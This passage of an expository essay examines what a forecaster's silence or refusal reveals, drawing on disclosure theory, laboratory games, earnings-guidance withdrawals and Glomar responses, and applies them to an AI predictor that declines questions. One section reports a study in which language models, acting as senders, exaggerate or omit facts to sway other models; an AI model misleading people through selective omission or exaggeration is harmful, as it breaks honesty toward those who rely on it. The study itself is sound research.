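This outcome is impossible if the standard is above 0.5, because even a bare pass is then impressive enough to show. It also doesn't occur with two standards, at 0.4 and 0.6. Sellers above 0.6 show the higher certificate, so only those below 0.6 remain in the silent group, and among them a pass at 0.4 is worth showing. Finer grades bring the result closer to full unraveling.

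Modesty is a poor explanation for a predictor's silence. Reverse unraveling requires a wish to impress, and a disinterested predictor doesn't mind looking anxious. A forecast is also about as fine a grade as there can be, since it can be any number from 0% to 100%. And the outside news that eventually confirms a forecast is often the event itself, which comes too late for anyone who had to decide whether to call in nurses. Reverse unraveling might explain why a hospital publishes no risk figure in the week before an inspection, and a predictor should consider this before treating the hospital's silence as evidence.

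A predictor might follow a rule of leaving some questions to better sources, such as an official bed count due on Friday. Declining under this rule is harmless because anyone can see from the calendar when the rule applies.

### Silence after a rumor

People often ask about a rumor they have already heard, and a refusal then affects how much they believe it. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Investors Infer From External News And Management Silence* describes a 2023 model by Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman in which investors hear outside news and don't know whether it matters for a company. Investors expect managers to confirm good news, so if managers stay quiet, investors conclude that the news probably doesn't apply to the company, and a share price that rose on the news may fall back. After bad news, silence makes it more likely that the news is relevant, though managers may also have nothing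 to say. In this model, managers sometimes disclose bad news of their own when it is less bad than what investors fear from the outside news.

Jung and Kwon noticed that if managers wait until investors have learned some bad news for themselves, and only then show that things aren't quite as bad as investors feared, investors can tell that the managers had been withholding information.

*Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) adds possibly fake news to the model of Dye, Jung and Kwon. The news concerns something internal to the firm, such as a clinical trial, so it can be real only if the manager already knows the result. Suppose managers disclosed every result above a fixed cut-off. If investors saw news of a result just above the cut-off and heard nothing from the manager, they would conclude that the news was fake and the manager probably uninformed.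 They would then pay noticeably more for the firm's shares than after news of a result just below the cut-off. A manager whose true result was just above the cut-off would therefore do better to stay quiet, so managers wouldn't keep to the fixed cut-off. Instead, they hide low results, disclose high ones, and disclose those in between at random, with better results disclosed more often. They also hide more than they would without the news.

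This mechanism applies to an AI predictor more directly than the others because it can work without any motive. Suppose 30% of the rumors that a bank is in trouble are true, and a predictor contradicts 80% of the false ones but never comments on a true one, to avoid starting a run. Of 100 rumors, it stays silent on all 30 true ones and on 14 of the 70 false ones, so its silence raises the chance that a rumor is true from 30% to 68%. The more false rumors it contradicts, the more damaging its silence becomes, and if it contradicted all of them, declining to comment would confirm the rumor.

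The same happens when people bring their own forecasts and ask for a second opinion. In *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025), a forecaster may learn that a colleague agrees. Suppose the colleague is right 80% of the time, never reveals disagreement, and reveals agreement with probability α. Silence then multiplies the odds that the forecaster is right by (1 − 0.8α) / (1 − 0.2α). If the colleague never reveals anything, silence changes nothing. A forecaster who starts out 70% confident should drop to about 61% after silence if the colleague reveals half of all agreements, and to about 37% if the colleague reveals every one. An AI system that readily endorses users' estimates but won't contradict them would put its users in the same position.

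## Do people draw the right conclusion from silence?

In experiments, people usually think too well of whoever stayed silent. Theory predicts that they will infer the worst, but they usually stop partway through the reasoning that leads to that conclusion. Assuming the worst can also be wrong, because real senders also withhold middling and even excellent results.

### The five-number game with real players

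The most direct test is the game that Jin and colleagues built, in which a sender reveals or withholds a number from 1 to 5 and a receiver guesses it. They ran it at Harvard Business School with 324 people, who each played 45 rounds with randomly chosen, anonymous partners. Everyone knew that the five numbers were equally likely and that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report. Receivers could guess in steps of one half. The payoffs in points were:

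- receiver: 110 − 20 × |number − guess|^1.4
- sender: 110 − 20 × |5 − guess|^1.4

A sender earned 110 points if the receiver guessed 5 and about 57 if the receiver guessed 3, but lost about 29 if the receiver guessed 1, whatever the number was.

Senders disclosed high numbers roughly as often as the theory predicts. They disclosed 95% of 5s, 94% of 4s and 81% of 3s. But they disclosed only 44% of 2s, though the theory predicts they would disclose them all, and 11% of 1s. Some players kept one role throughout and others switched roles at random. Only one group learned the true number after every round.

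| Group | 2s disclosed | Average number behind silence | Average guess after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 42% | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| Changing roles, no feedback | 43% | 1.80 | 2.28 |
| Changing roles, feedback | 50% | 1.68 | 1.90 |

A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers. With fixed roles and no feedback, silent senders' numbers averaged 1.27 below that, but receivers' guesses averaged only 0.76 below it. Receivers therefore made about 60% of the needed adjustment, and the proportion was the same with changing roles. Because their guesses averaged above 2, a sender with a 2 did better on average by hiding it.

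Receivers misjudged what senders do. After the 45 rounds, receivers in the groups without feedback estimated that about 27% of senders with a 2 had disclosed it, but the true figure was about 42%, so they thought silence hid more 2s than it did. Senders understood receivers much better. Those with fixed roles estimated the average guess after silence at 2.27, close to the actual 2.24. Many people hid low numbers shrewdly as senders but trusted silence too much as receivers. Raising the payoffs tenfold made little difference to receivers' losses. In a version with ten numbers, receivers' average guess after silence was 3.4, while the true average was 2.6.

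Feedback after every round did help. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who got it guessed 1.50 on average after silence, and the true average was 1.46. Jin and colleagues describe this as convergence to the theory, which slightly overstates the result, since senders still hid a third of their 2s in the last five rounds. Receivers had learned to guess accurately after silence from these senders, without coming to assume the worst. But they had learned little about how the senders behaved, and still thought senders had revealed 32% of 2s when the true share was 50%.

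Statistics didn't improve players' guesses the way this experience did. Jin and colleagues showed players how often senders had disclosed each number and then had them play five more rounds. Among players without earlier feedback, the average guess after silence went from 2.13 to 2.17, while the true average was about 1.6. The revised study found no significant effect, although the same researchers had reported in an earlier VoxEU column that such a summary improved guesses. If this carries over to predictors, an operator who publishes statistics about refusals can't count on ordinary users to draw the right conclusion from them. The study's 2021 published version limits its main claim to audiences that don't get repeated feedback.

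### Why some laboratories found more unraveling

Earlier experiments came closer to the theory. Jin and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in which buyers bid against each other for items that sellers could describe or leave undescribed. Both the quality of the undescribed items and the prices buyers paid for them unraveled. In a 1999 study by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, sellers' reports also converged on the theory's prediction, but sellers in that study could reject a price.

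These designs test a market more than a person's reading of silence. Jin and colleagues point out that auctions, particularly ones where the winner pays their own bid, let other biases affect disclosure. Bidders in such auctions also have reason to offer less than they think an item is worth, so a low bid needn't mean they distrust the seller's silence.

In a 2015 experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, workers could reveal their productivity to an employer that was a computer following a fixed strategy, so nobody could misread silence. Disclosure was still incomplete, which suggests that credulous receivers aren't the only reason unraveling stops. Senders also have to think through several steps.

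### What shoppers and filmgoers missed

Outside the laboratory, researchers can easily see who stays silent but have to infer from sales how people interpret the silence. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the change, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not, so a missing label was a good sign that a dressing was high in fat. Yet sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly once they had to be labeled, which suggests that some shoppers had not drawn that conclusion.

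If shoppers had assumed the worst about unlabeled bottles, they would have learned nothing bad from the labels on the fattest dressings. But the drop doesn't prove that shoppers were naive. Fat content varied widely among the unlabeled dressings, so a shopper who correctly expected an average amount would still have learned that some had more. Labels may also have prompted some shoppers to think about fat when they otherwise wouldn't have.

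Films give a closer look at how audiences interpret silence, because critics eventually rate even the films that studios hide from them. In *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) studied all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 US theaters from 2000 to 2009. Studios kept 163 of them from critics until release, a practice known as cold opening. When the reviews came out, these films scored about 32 percentile points lower on average than the others, so a lack of reviews was a strong sign of a poor film.

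Filmgoers seem to have largely missed that a film withheld from critics before release, or "cold-opened", is probably worse than average. Cold-opened films took 20% to 30% more at the US box office than reviewed films of similar quality, budget and advertising. Brown and colleagues explain this with a model in which people work through only the first few steps of unraveling. A filmgoer who takes no steps assumes that an unreviewed film is average. An earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review?*, a companion study, estimated that filmgoers take one or two steps.

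Studios may have learned the benefit of cold-opening films, or releasing them without showing them to critics first, before filmgoers learned to be wary of it. Among films with known budgets, the share that studios cold-opened rose from about 6% in 2000 to 2005 to 18% in 2006 to 2009. The extra opening-weekend revenue for these films was about 6% in the first period, too little to distinguish from zero, and about 35% in the second. The premium showed no sign of shrinking even though filmgoers had more unreviewed films to learn from.

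Brown and colleagues warn that the link may not be causal, since studios choose which films to hide and probably choose those that gain most from it. Horror films, for example, were overrepresented. Two other findings make naive filmgoers a more likely explanation. Viewers rated cold-opened films lower than expected from the critics' scores, as people do when a film disappoints them. The earlier version of the companion study, covering 856 films, found no premium in foreign markets or DVD sales, where many buyers could already have read reviews. The published version, *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), estimated the domestic premium at 10% to 30% across 1,303 films.

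### When assuming the worst is a mistake

A restaurant customer in Maricopa County, Arizona, could make the opposite mistake. In 2011 the county began offering restaurants a hygiene grade from A to D. Before each routine inspection, the inspector asks whether the restaurant wants its grade posted online. If the manager says no, the website shows "not participating". Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, worked out the missing grades from the detailed inspection results, which the county publishes anyway.

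Restaurants agreed to post their grades after 58% of inspections. The rate was 66% for inspections that earned an A, 49% for a B and 30% for a C or D, so silence was a bad sign. But it was a weak one, because 49% of the restaurants that opted out would have had an A, and a diner who assumed a D would nearly always have been wrong. These rates imply that about 60% of all inspections earned an A, so a diner who saw "not participating" should have lowered their estimate of the chance of an A from about 60% to 49%.

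Several of the theory's conditions fail here. Managers have to choose before they know the grade, and an employee may decline if the manager is out. The very cleanest restaurants disclosed less often than those that only just earned an A (60% versus 67%). Bederson and colleagues attribute this mainly to restaurants relying on their reputation, as in Harbaugh and To's model. Their data cover what restaurants did but not what diners concluded.

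Top business schools often don't mention their rankings. Luca and Smith (2015), in *Strategic Disclosure*, checked the websites of 240 US schools in spring 2012 and found that 65% displayed a ranking. Schools ranked 26th to 50th were 66 percentage points more likely than the top ten to mention a ranking from one of five leading publishers. An applicant who took silence to mean a low rank would have put some of the best schools at the bottom.

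When schools did mention a ranking, in 72% of cases they left out or blurred a detail, for example by writing "top 20" when they were 20th. Grossman's skeptical buyers would read "top 20" as exactly 20th, so schools would gain nothing by being vague. That so many are vague anyway suggests they expect more trusting readers.

### Language models as senders and receivers

AI systems increasingly read documents from which other parties have left things out. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), five language models played sender and receiver against each other in simulated hiring, insurance claims and used-car sales. The sender knows several facts and can state, exaggerate or omit each one, with a small penalty for every claim it makes. The receiver has a limited budget for checking claims, and then estimates all the facts, including the omitted ones.

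The study defines a receiver's "pessimism" as how far its estimates of omitted facts fall below its prior expectations, weighted by importance. In the five-number game, human receivers with fixed roles had a pessimism of 0.76, below the correct 1.27. The study scores accuracy separately because more pessimism isn't always better.

Models that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers, which resembles the gap among Jin and colleagues' human players. Receivers improved when Mahmud and colleagues gave them written guidance drawn from the best earlier games. A receiver can still notice an omission and misread it. In one of the study's illustrations, a claimant's system leaves out a patient's risk factors and stresses the symptoms. The insurer's system notes that the risk factors are missing but wrongly associates their absence with severe complaints, so it assesses the claim too favorably.

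The game differs from plain disclosure because senders can lie and checking is costly, so misreading silence can't explain all of a receiver's errors. No one seems to have published a test of language models on the simple five-number game. The party game Chameleon is a more distant relative. All players but one know a secret word and give clues related to it, while the remaining player tries to guess it. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025), language models that knew the word gave too much away and won less than 23% of the time, the rate they could have achieved with clues that ignored the word. A model told to keep something secret may therefore reveal it through what it does say.

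### A trusting public and a few careful readers

None of these experiments tests how people read an AI predictor's refusal to forecast. A simple, direct test would show people a predictor's past record, have the predictor decline a question, and ask them how likely they now think the event is. Until someone runs one, the five-number game offers a rough guide, though people may well treat a machine's refusal differently from a choice by someone who stands to gain.

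In the hospital ward, the risk averages 24% if nobody changes plans, and managers call in nurses when they think it exceeds 50%. If a refusal should raise their estimate to 60% but they move only three-fifths of the way there, they stop at about 46% and don't call in nurses. Managers who underreact this much would act only on refusals that should have raised their estimate above about 67%. The refusal then changes their plans less than the theory predicts, but it leaves them underprepared.

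The managers would also struggle to learn from experience. Receivers in the laboratory saw the exact number they had misjudged, whereas a manager sees only whether the ward overflowed. If the managers call in nurses after a refusal, the risk falls to 20%, and after several quiet weekends they may conclude that refusals mean very little.

A trading firm can interpret refusals more accurately by recording thousands of them and what followed. In the earlier bank example, a refusal should raise the estimated probability that the bank is short of cash from 10% to 68%. If depositors' estimates rose by only 60% of that amount on average, they would reach about 45%, though some depositors might ignore the refusal and others might read it correctly. A trading program with good records would use 68% and could sell the bank's shares within seconds. The falling share price might then alarm depositors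 who had ignored the refusal, so an operator who tested refusals only on ordinary users could badly underestimate their effect.

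## What happens when companies stop issuing forecasts?

Many listed companies publish forecasts of their own results, known as earnings guidance. A company usually gives this guidance when it reports its latest earnings, as a number or a range for the next quarter's earnings per share. US law requires the earnings report but has never required the forecast, so a company can stop forecasting at any time. If it stops, its share price soon reflects how investors interpret the silence, and a few months later the company must publish the earnings it declined to forecast. Researchers can then check whether investors were right, which makes earnings guidance the best-measured case of what happens when a forecaster stops forecasting.

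### Why companies forecast, and why they stop

Analysts publish their own forecasts of a company's earnings, and investors tend to punish the company if it misses them. Managers therefore use guidance to lead analysts towards a figure the company can reach. Guidance can also affect the earnings it predicts, because managers who have announced a target have a reason to hit it. Houston, Lev and Tucker (2008) explain in *To Guide or Not to Guide?* that regulators worry some managers do so by cutting research and other long-term spending. An earnings forecast may therefore make itself true while harming the company, unlike a forecast for the hospital ward, which would always make itself false.

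For this reason, critics such as the investor Warren Buffett and the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, have urged companies to give up quarterly guidance. Coca-Cola did so in December 2002, saying it wanted investors to focus on the long term, and other companies followed in early 2003. *Is Silence Golden?* (Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, 2006) collected the reasons companies gave for stopping. About 28% gave none. Among the rest, the most common reasons were that earnings were hard to predict (25%) and that the company wanted to focus on the long term (23%). At least 13 companies pointed out that others had stopped too.

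Companies that stop issuing forecasts rarely give poor results as a reason, but poor results most clearly distinguish them from companies that continue. Houston and colleagues found that losses, falling earnings and missed forecasts became more common as companies got closer to stopping. Companies were also more likely to stop if they had just changed their chief executive or finance chief, or if analysts already disagreed widely about their earnings. Silence can therefore mean bad news or real difficulty in forecasting, much as in Dye's model.

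Houston and colleagues found no increase in total long-term investment after companies stopped issuing guidance. If guidance had made managers shortsighted, investment should have risen. Research spending rose in one of their tests, but not when they used other statistical methods.

### What a public announcement does to the share price

Chen and colleagues searched press releases and conference calls from October 2000 to January 2006 for companies that publicly renounced quarterly guidance. They started in October 2000 because a new US rule then ended private guidance to analysts, so companies that stopped forecasting publicly were no longer forecasting privately either. They found 96 companies, of which 72 dropped guidance and 24 switched to annual forecasts only. They compared these with 901 companies that gave quarterly forecasts around the same time and kept doing so. Over the previous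 year, shares of the companies that stopped had lagged the market by 10% on average, while those of the comparison companies had beaten it by 17%.

The price test covered 73 of the companies that stopped issuing forecasts. Over the three days around the announcement, their shares fell by an average of 4.8%, after adjustments for the market and for any surprise in the latest earnings. The earnings adjustment matters because 54 of the 73 announced the decision with their quarterly results. Shares in the other 19 fell by a similar amount, so disappointing results on the same day can't be the whole explanation. Shares in about a third of the 73 companies didn't fall.

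Investors might sell because they infer that earnings will be worse than they thought, or because they see the shares as riskier now that the company tells them less. Chen and colleagues found that shares fell more at companies where analysts later made larger cuts to their forecasts for the next quarter. Shares of companies that stopped forecasting also became more sensitive to swings in the whole market, a standard measure of risk, but those with the largest increase in sensitivity didn't fall further than the others. Most of the fall therefore seems to reflect bad news that was coming anyway.

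The study can't establish an exact proportion. Share prices still fell significantly after adjusting for cuts in next-quarter forecasts, perhaps because investors also expected bad news further ahead. Some companies also lowered their outlook in the same release that announced the end of their guidance, so investors were reacting to both. The 4.8% figure may therefore overstate the immediate effect of the silence itself.

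Even so, investors seem to have reacted too little. *Do Firms Get "Stuck" Issuing Quarterly Earnings Guidance?* (Call, Melessa and Volant, 2024) reports that the version of the Chen study published in 2011 found that shares in companies that stopped issuing forecasts kept lagging the market over the following year. Investors who had fully allowed for the bad news behind the silence would have marked the shares down at once. Receivers in the five-number game made the same kind of mistake when they guessed too high after a blank message, although professional investors have far more money at stake.

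The fall was also smaller for companies with a good record of meeting analysts' forecasts and for those that said they wanted to focus on the long term. But the companies that stopped forecasting had, as a group, no more long-term shareholders than the comparison companies, which casts doubt on that stated reason. Investors may have believed a claim that is easy to make, or the companies that made it may have had better prospects in ways the study didn't measure. This part of the analysis covered only about 50 companies, too few to rule out either explanation.

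### Companies that stop without saying so

Most companies that stop forecasting don't announce it. Houston and colleagues found 222 companies that stopped giving quarterly guidance between 2002 and early 2005, and compared them with 676 that continued. They counted a company as having stopped if it had given guidance in at least three of the previous four quarters and then gave none for the next four. Only 26 of the 222 announced the decision, and most of them continued to give annual forecasts.

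Bad news usually followed when companies stopped issuing forecasts. Their earnings over the next four quarters compared badly with those of companies that kept forecasting. By October 2006, 68 of those that stopped had resumed quarterly guidance, typically after six quarters, and some evidence suggests they had done better in the meantime than those that stayed silent. Companies that publicly announce they are stopping seem to stay silent longer. Chen and colleagues found that only four of the 96 they studied appeared to have gone back on their announcements.

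Researchers can't measure a three-day price reaction for companies that stop forecasting quietly, because there is no announcement date. The 4.8% figure therefore applies only to companies that announced they were stopping. Houston and colleagues found that 20 such companies had better earnings but worse stock returns than those that stopped quietly. Poor returns may have pressured the announcers to explain themselves, and the others may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to their deteriorating earnings.

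Both studies found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate and analysts disagreed more after companies stopped issuing guidance. Chen and colleagues found no drop in the number of analysts covering each company, but Houston and colleagues found a loss of about 0.6 analysts per company. That loss was concentrated among companies that stopped quietly, which may explain why the two studies differ.

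Companies that stop issuing guidance often promise to provide other information about their prospects instead. Chen and colleagues found that these companies' press releases contained more words after guidance ended. Houston and colleagues counted statements about the future in the press releases, official filings and conference calls of 97 such companies. The number fell at 46 companies and rose at 30. Counting these statements tests the promise better than counting words, because a company can write more about the past quarter without helping anyone forecast the next one.

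Although analysts' forecasts get worse, investors pay more attention to their advice. Palmon, Peng and Yezegel, in *Earnings guidance stoppage and the value of financial analysts' research*, found that once a company stops issuing guidance, its share price reacts more strongly when analysts change their recommendations. The effect is larger for companies that outsiders find hard to assess, and it reverses if the company resumes guidance. Analysts also write longer and more frequent reports, with more about the future. This partly makes up for the missing guidance, but a forecaster's silence also gives more influence to others whose forecasts have become less accurate.

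### When hundreds of companies fell silent together

Between 16 March and 31 May 2020, 851 US companies withdrew forecasts because of the pandemic. *Management Guidance Withdrawals During the Pandemic*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Ole-Kristian Hope and three colleagues, compares 272 companies that did so in March with others that had issued guidance before February and left it in place through June. Trading in a company's shares rose sharply when it withdrew its forecast, so investors had clearly noticed, but prices didn't fall significantly. Analysts disagreed more about the company's earnings afterwards but didn't lower their forecasts on average, so they had lost information without concluding that the news was bad.

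Investors appear to have been right, since companies were more likely to withdraw guidance if the pandemic affected them heavily or their share prices had become more volatile. Expected poor performance made no significant difference.

By Bayes' rule, a company's silence is weaker evidence of bad earnings when many companies have stopped forecasting for a shared reason. Suppose one company in ten has bad earnings ahead, and that in an ordinary quarter 10% of those companies stop forecasting but only 1% of the others do. A company that stops has about a 53% chance of bad earnings. Now suppose a pandemic makes 40% of all companies stop, whatever their prospects, while the remaining 60% behave as usual. In total, 46% of the companies with bad earnings ahead now stop, against 40.6% of the others, so stopping raises the chance of bad earnings only from 10% to about 11%. Investors who didn't know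 about the shared cause would still read each silence as a 53% chance of bad earnings.

The 4.8% fall and the lack of a significant fall in 2020 aren't directly comparable. The companies in 2020 withdrew existing forecasts and could be expected to resume later, whereas Chen and colleagues left out companies that said they were only pausing. Large swings in share prices in March 2020 would also have made a fall of a few percent harder to detect.

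Call and colleagues identified 180 companies that had regularly given quarterly guidance in 2018 and 2019 and suspended it in spring 2020. By the end of 2021, 110 had resumed and 70 had not. The share that had not resumed was more than three times the usual rate of stopping over the previous decade.

They conclude that some of the 70 had wanted to stop for years but feared the market's reaction. Before the pandemic, these companies had met analysts' expectations less often than those that later resumed, and analysts had responded less to their guidance. Their shares had also traded more heavily around earnings announcements, a sign that investors were preoccupied with quarterly results. The pandemic had affected the two groups about equally.

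The strongest evidence comes from later share prices. Companies that stopped forecasting between 2010 and 2019 later lagged the market, but those that stopped during the pandemic beat it over the next six and twelve months. This suggests that many sound companies had kept forecasting only because stopping would have made them look troubled. However, the pandemic result comes from a single unusual period, when many shares were recovering together. The sample of 180 companies also included only those that stayed listed until the end of 2021, which may have inflated the returns.

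In spring 2020 nobody could tell which companies were pausing their forecasts and which were stopping for good. Call and colleagues relate companies' earlier reluctance to stop to a theory by Einhorn and Ziv. A company that forecasts regularly shows investors that it is able to forecast, so when it stops, they are less willing to believe that it doesn't know. As an example, Call and colleagues cite Apple, whose share price fell 7% in 2018 when the company stopped giving figures for iPhone sales.

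### Tariffs in 2025 and a lone withdrawal in 2026

A smaller wave of withdrawals followed the US tariff announcements of April 2025. Delta Air Lines withdrew its full-year forecast because of "current uncertainty", Fortune reported. The pharmacy chain Walgreens withdrew its forecast the same week, though because of a pending takeover. A Reuters list, *FACTBOX-Companies withdraw guidance amid Trump's tariffs*, adds Alaska Air and the carmakers Mercedes, Stellantis and Volvo Cars. In a Fortune newsletter, Colvin (2025) argued that the turmoil was a perfect opportunity for chief executives to stop issuing quarterly forecasts, because investors wouldn't be alarmed to hear that next quarter's profits were unknowable.

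That prediction fits the evidence from 2020, but researchers don't yet seem to have tested it on share prices from 2025. It would be hard to test in some cases, because the companies announced bad news when they withdrew their forecasts. Mercedes reported sharply lower profits, and Volvo Cars announced large cost cuts.

May (2025), in *A Survey of How Public Companies are Providing Guidance*, reviewed how 100 large US companies worded the forecasts in their earnings releases, most of them from April and May. Twenty companies specifically excluded tariffs. Their forecasts were in effect conditional, like the one for the ward if nobody changes plans. Investors can see how the business is doing apart from tariffs, but have to estimate the effect of tariffs themselves.

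Investors can react sharply even when only one company withdraws its forecast, for reasons specific to that company. On 2 December 2026, according to Reuters' *C3.ai withdraws full-year forecast as it shifts to new C3 Code business model*, the software company C3.ai withdrew its forecast because its change of product made near-term results harder to predict. Its shares fell 16% in after-hours trading, even though its quarterly revenue was slightly above analysts' estimates and its loss was smaller than they expected. Part of the fall may reflect doubts about the new product or the 29% drop in revenue from a year earlier, so this case can't show how much the missing forecast contributed.

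### A practice in decline

Investors also learn less from a company's silence when silence is normal. According to FCLTGlobal, a group that campaigns for long-term investing, close to half of large US companies gave quarterly earnings guidance in 2004, but only 21% did in 2023. Fewer than 1% of the companies in a leading index of European shares do. An investor therefore learns almost nothing when a European company gives no quarterly forecast, but has reason to ask why when a US company stops after forecasting every quarter for ten years.

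FCLTGlobal also disputes the idea that guidance supports a company's value. From 2010 to 2023, the market value of companies without quarterly guidance grew by 19.8% a year, compared with 7.7% for companies that issued it. But the first group includes Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, whose growth surely had other causes, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen to a typical company that stopped issuing guidance. It does show that companies can prosper without quarterly forecasts.

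Other evidence suggests that stopping forecasts does little lasting damage by itself. Chen and colleagues found no significant change in the volatility of stoppers' share prices, although managers often fear an increase. Call and colleagues cite research that found that companies that stop have more long-term investors, who care less about the next quarter. The later gains of companies that stopped during the pandemic are also consistent with little lasting damage. The fall in share price when a company stops on its own is therefore better explained by a change in the earnings investors expect than by a permanent penalty for silence.

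A current US proposal concerns reports of past results, which are compulsory. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of every quarter, as the SEC (2026) announced. The CFA Institute, which wants companies to end quarterly forecasts, opposes less frequent reports, according to Almazora (2026) in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*. The campaign group behind Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No* (2026) counts more than 200,000 public comments, and cites an Ohio State University tracker that found 99% of them opposed. In mid-October the SEC was still finalising the rules on its 2026 agenda, as Ouseph (2026) reported in *SEC Reporting Changes Are Coming. Is Your Infrastructure Ready?*

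When every company has to report each quarter, investors can't infer anything from a company's doing so. The law firm Fenwick notes that under the proposal, companies that chose twice-yearly reports could still volunteer first- and third-quarter results. Investors would then have to decide what it meant when a company didn't volunteer them.

### What carries over to an AI predictor

The 4.8% figure doesn't apply to an AI predictor because, unlike a company, the predictor may have no stake in what people believe. Three influences on how investors interpret silence probably do apply, because they affect how likely a forecaster is to stay silent in good and bad cases, whatever it wants.

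If a predictor has forecast a ward's risk every Friday for a year, users will assume that it has the data and can do so again. They will then read more into a refusal, because missing data will seem a less likely explanation. A predictor that had never answered questions about the ward would reveal less by declining. An operator who expects to need refusals on some topic should therefore consider this before letting the system answer routinely.

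Users will also look for a reason. Investors reacted less negatively to companies that said they had stopped forecasting to focus on the long term, even though the evidence for that motive was weak. A predictor that outputs "this ward's data feed is down" may cause less alarm than one that declines without explanation. But the explanation helps only while people believe it, and if they find that the feed was working on some of those weekends, they will have reason to doubt it even when it is true.

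The third influence is how many questions the predictor declines at once. If an outage makes it decline questions about every hospital in a region, a refusal about one ward reveals little to users who can see how widespread the refusals are. Investors in 2020 read about the withdrawals in the news, but someone who asks about one ward sees only one refusal. The operator could fix this with a public status page that lists which topics are affected and since when.

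When a predictor stops forecasting on many topics at once, its operator can also drop one of them permanently without people noticing at first, as some companies seem to have dropped guidance in the pandemic. But once the predictor resumes forecasts for every other ward in the region, people will again ask what is different about the one it still declines.

Companies that quietly stopped issuing forecasts are a poor guide to a predictor's refusals, because investors had to notice that a usual forecast was missing. A person who asks a predictor a question always sees that it has declined, so in this respect a refusal is more like a public announcement. If people also bet on the question in a prediction market, operators could measure the refusal's effect in a similar way, by comparing the market's price just before and just after it. They would need to leave out cases where other news broke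 at the same time, which was the main difficulty with the 54 companies that announced they would stop forecasting along with their results.

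## Can a predictor make its refusals uninformative by committing in advance?

Investors learn from a company's silence because the company chose it after seeing its own figures. A forecaster could try to prevent such inferences by *committing* to a refusal rule before it knows the answer, in a way the audience can rely on. Spy agencies and navies have done something similar for decades by refusing to confirm or deny certain facts, whether or not they are true. This can work, but a single exception may make the refusals informative again.

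### The ship that gave the reply its name

In March 1975, US news outlets reported that the Hughes Glomar Explorer, supposedly a private research ship, belonged to the government. The CIA had reportedly built it to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from 17,000 feet down, under the cover story that the businessman Howard Hughes was mining the seabed. Other reports described how the CIA had tried to talk editors out of publishing the story. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist at Rolling Stone, asked the CIA for its records of those attempts under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people see government records unless an exemption applies. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having such records, because whether they existed was itself secret. Lawyers now call this a Glomar response.

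In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit appeals court compared the case to a request for a document that said either "yes, we have such records" or "no, we don't". It didn't decide whether the CIA could withhold that answer. It sent the case back because the lower court had relied on secret affidavits, and it required the CIA to first explain its refusal publicly in as much detail as possible.

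The refusal lasted about two years. In a Los Angeles tax case, the government had already disclosed some involvement with the ship, and in May 1977 the new Carter administration admitted that the project was the CIA's. The CIA acknowledged 154 documents of the kind Phillippi wanted. It released 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld four.

Phillippi sued for the rest and lost. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1981), the D.C. Circuit pointed out that the submarine story might itself be a second cover story. It wrote that there might be much left to hide, and "if there is not, that itself may be worth ...". If the CIA confirmed true stories and refused to comment on false ones, foreign agencies could tell them apart, so the CIA had reason to respond to every story the same way.

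### Refusing when there is nothing to hide

A Glomar response, in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that it has records, protects a secret only if the agency also gives it when there is no secret. The US Department of Justice's guidance for federal agencies, *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986), explains why, using requests for investigation files on named people. Suppose an agency answers nine requests by saying it has no records, then gets a tenth about someone who does have a file. Refusing to confirm or deny only the tenth would effectively reveal that the file exists, so the agency has to give the same response to all ten.

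The guidance allows exceptions if the person has died, has consented or already faces public charges. Outsiders can usually check these facts, so the exceptions reveal little. But the agency must also read the files before refusing, and release them if the public interest is strong enough, for example if they record a final finding of misconduct against a senior official. Because the decision depends partly on what the files contain, a refusal about a senior official is slight evidence that they contain no such finding, even when the agency follows its rule faithfully.

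The US Navy has long refused to say whether any particular ship carries nuclear weapons, even if it carries none. This keeps enemies from identifying the armed ships, but it also keeps friendly governments from knowing which ships are unarmed. When New Zealand banned nuclear-armed ships from its ports in 1984, the navy wouldn't confirm that any ship was unarmed, so the ban affected unarmed ships too.

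The British government applies the same policy to its agents' identities. In May 2003, newspapers named Freddie Scappaticci as "Stakeknife", a British agent inside the IRA, which was known to kill informers. He denied it and asked the security minister for Northern Ireland to confirm that he was not. She refused, and he took her to court.

*In the Matter of an Application by Freddie Scappaticci for Judicial Review* (2003), a judgment of the High Court of Justice in Northern Ireland, sets out the government's reasons for neither confirming nor denying that someone is an agent. Confirming it puts that person in danger. Denying it may endanger someone else under suspicion, and once the government has cleared one person, its silence about the next suggests that this person is an agent. The judge added that the government couldn't solve this by denying every allegation, because its denials would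 then mean nothing. He accepted that Scappaticci's life was in danger but dismissed the case.

The government told the court that it could depart from the policy for an overriding reason but also had to consider how an exception would affect later refusals. More than 20 years later, the Northern Ireland secretary was still waiting for a court ruling before deciding whether to name Stakeknife officially, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court ruling on Troubles disclosure a 'grim day for truth'*.

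In that ruling, in December 2025, the Supreme Court stopped a coroner from disclosing summaries of secret files in an inquest into a 1994 murder in Belfast. Human rights campaigners told The Irish Times, in *UK court rules against release of Troubles-era information in far-reaching judgment* (2025), that ministers could use the policy to hide the part state agents played in killings. A blanket refusal can hide failures as well as legitimate secrets. If a predictor never answers questions on a topic, people can't find out whether it forecasts that topic badly.

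### How exceptions undo the policy

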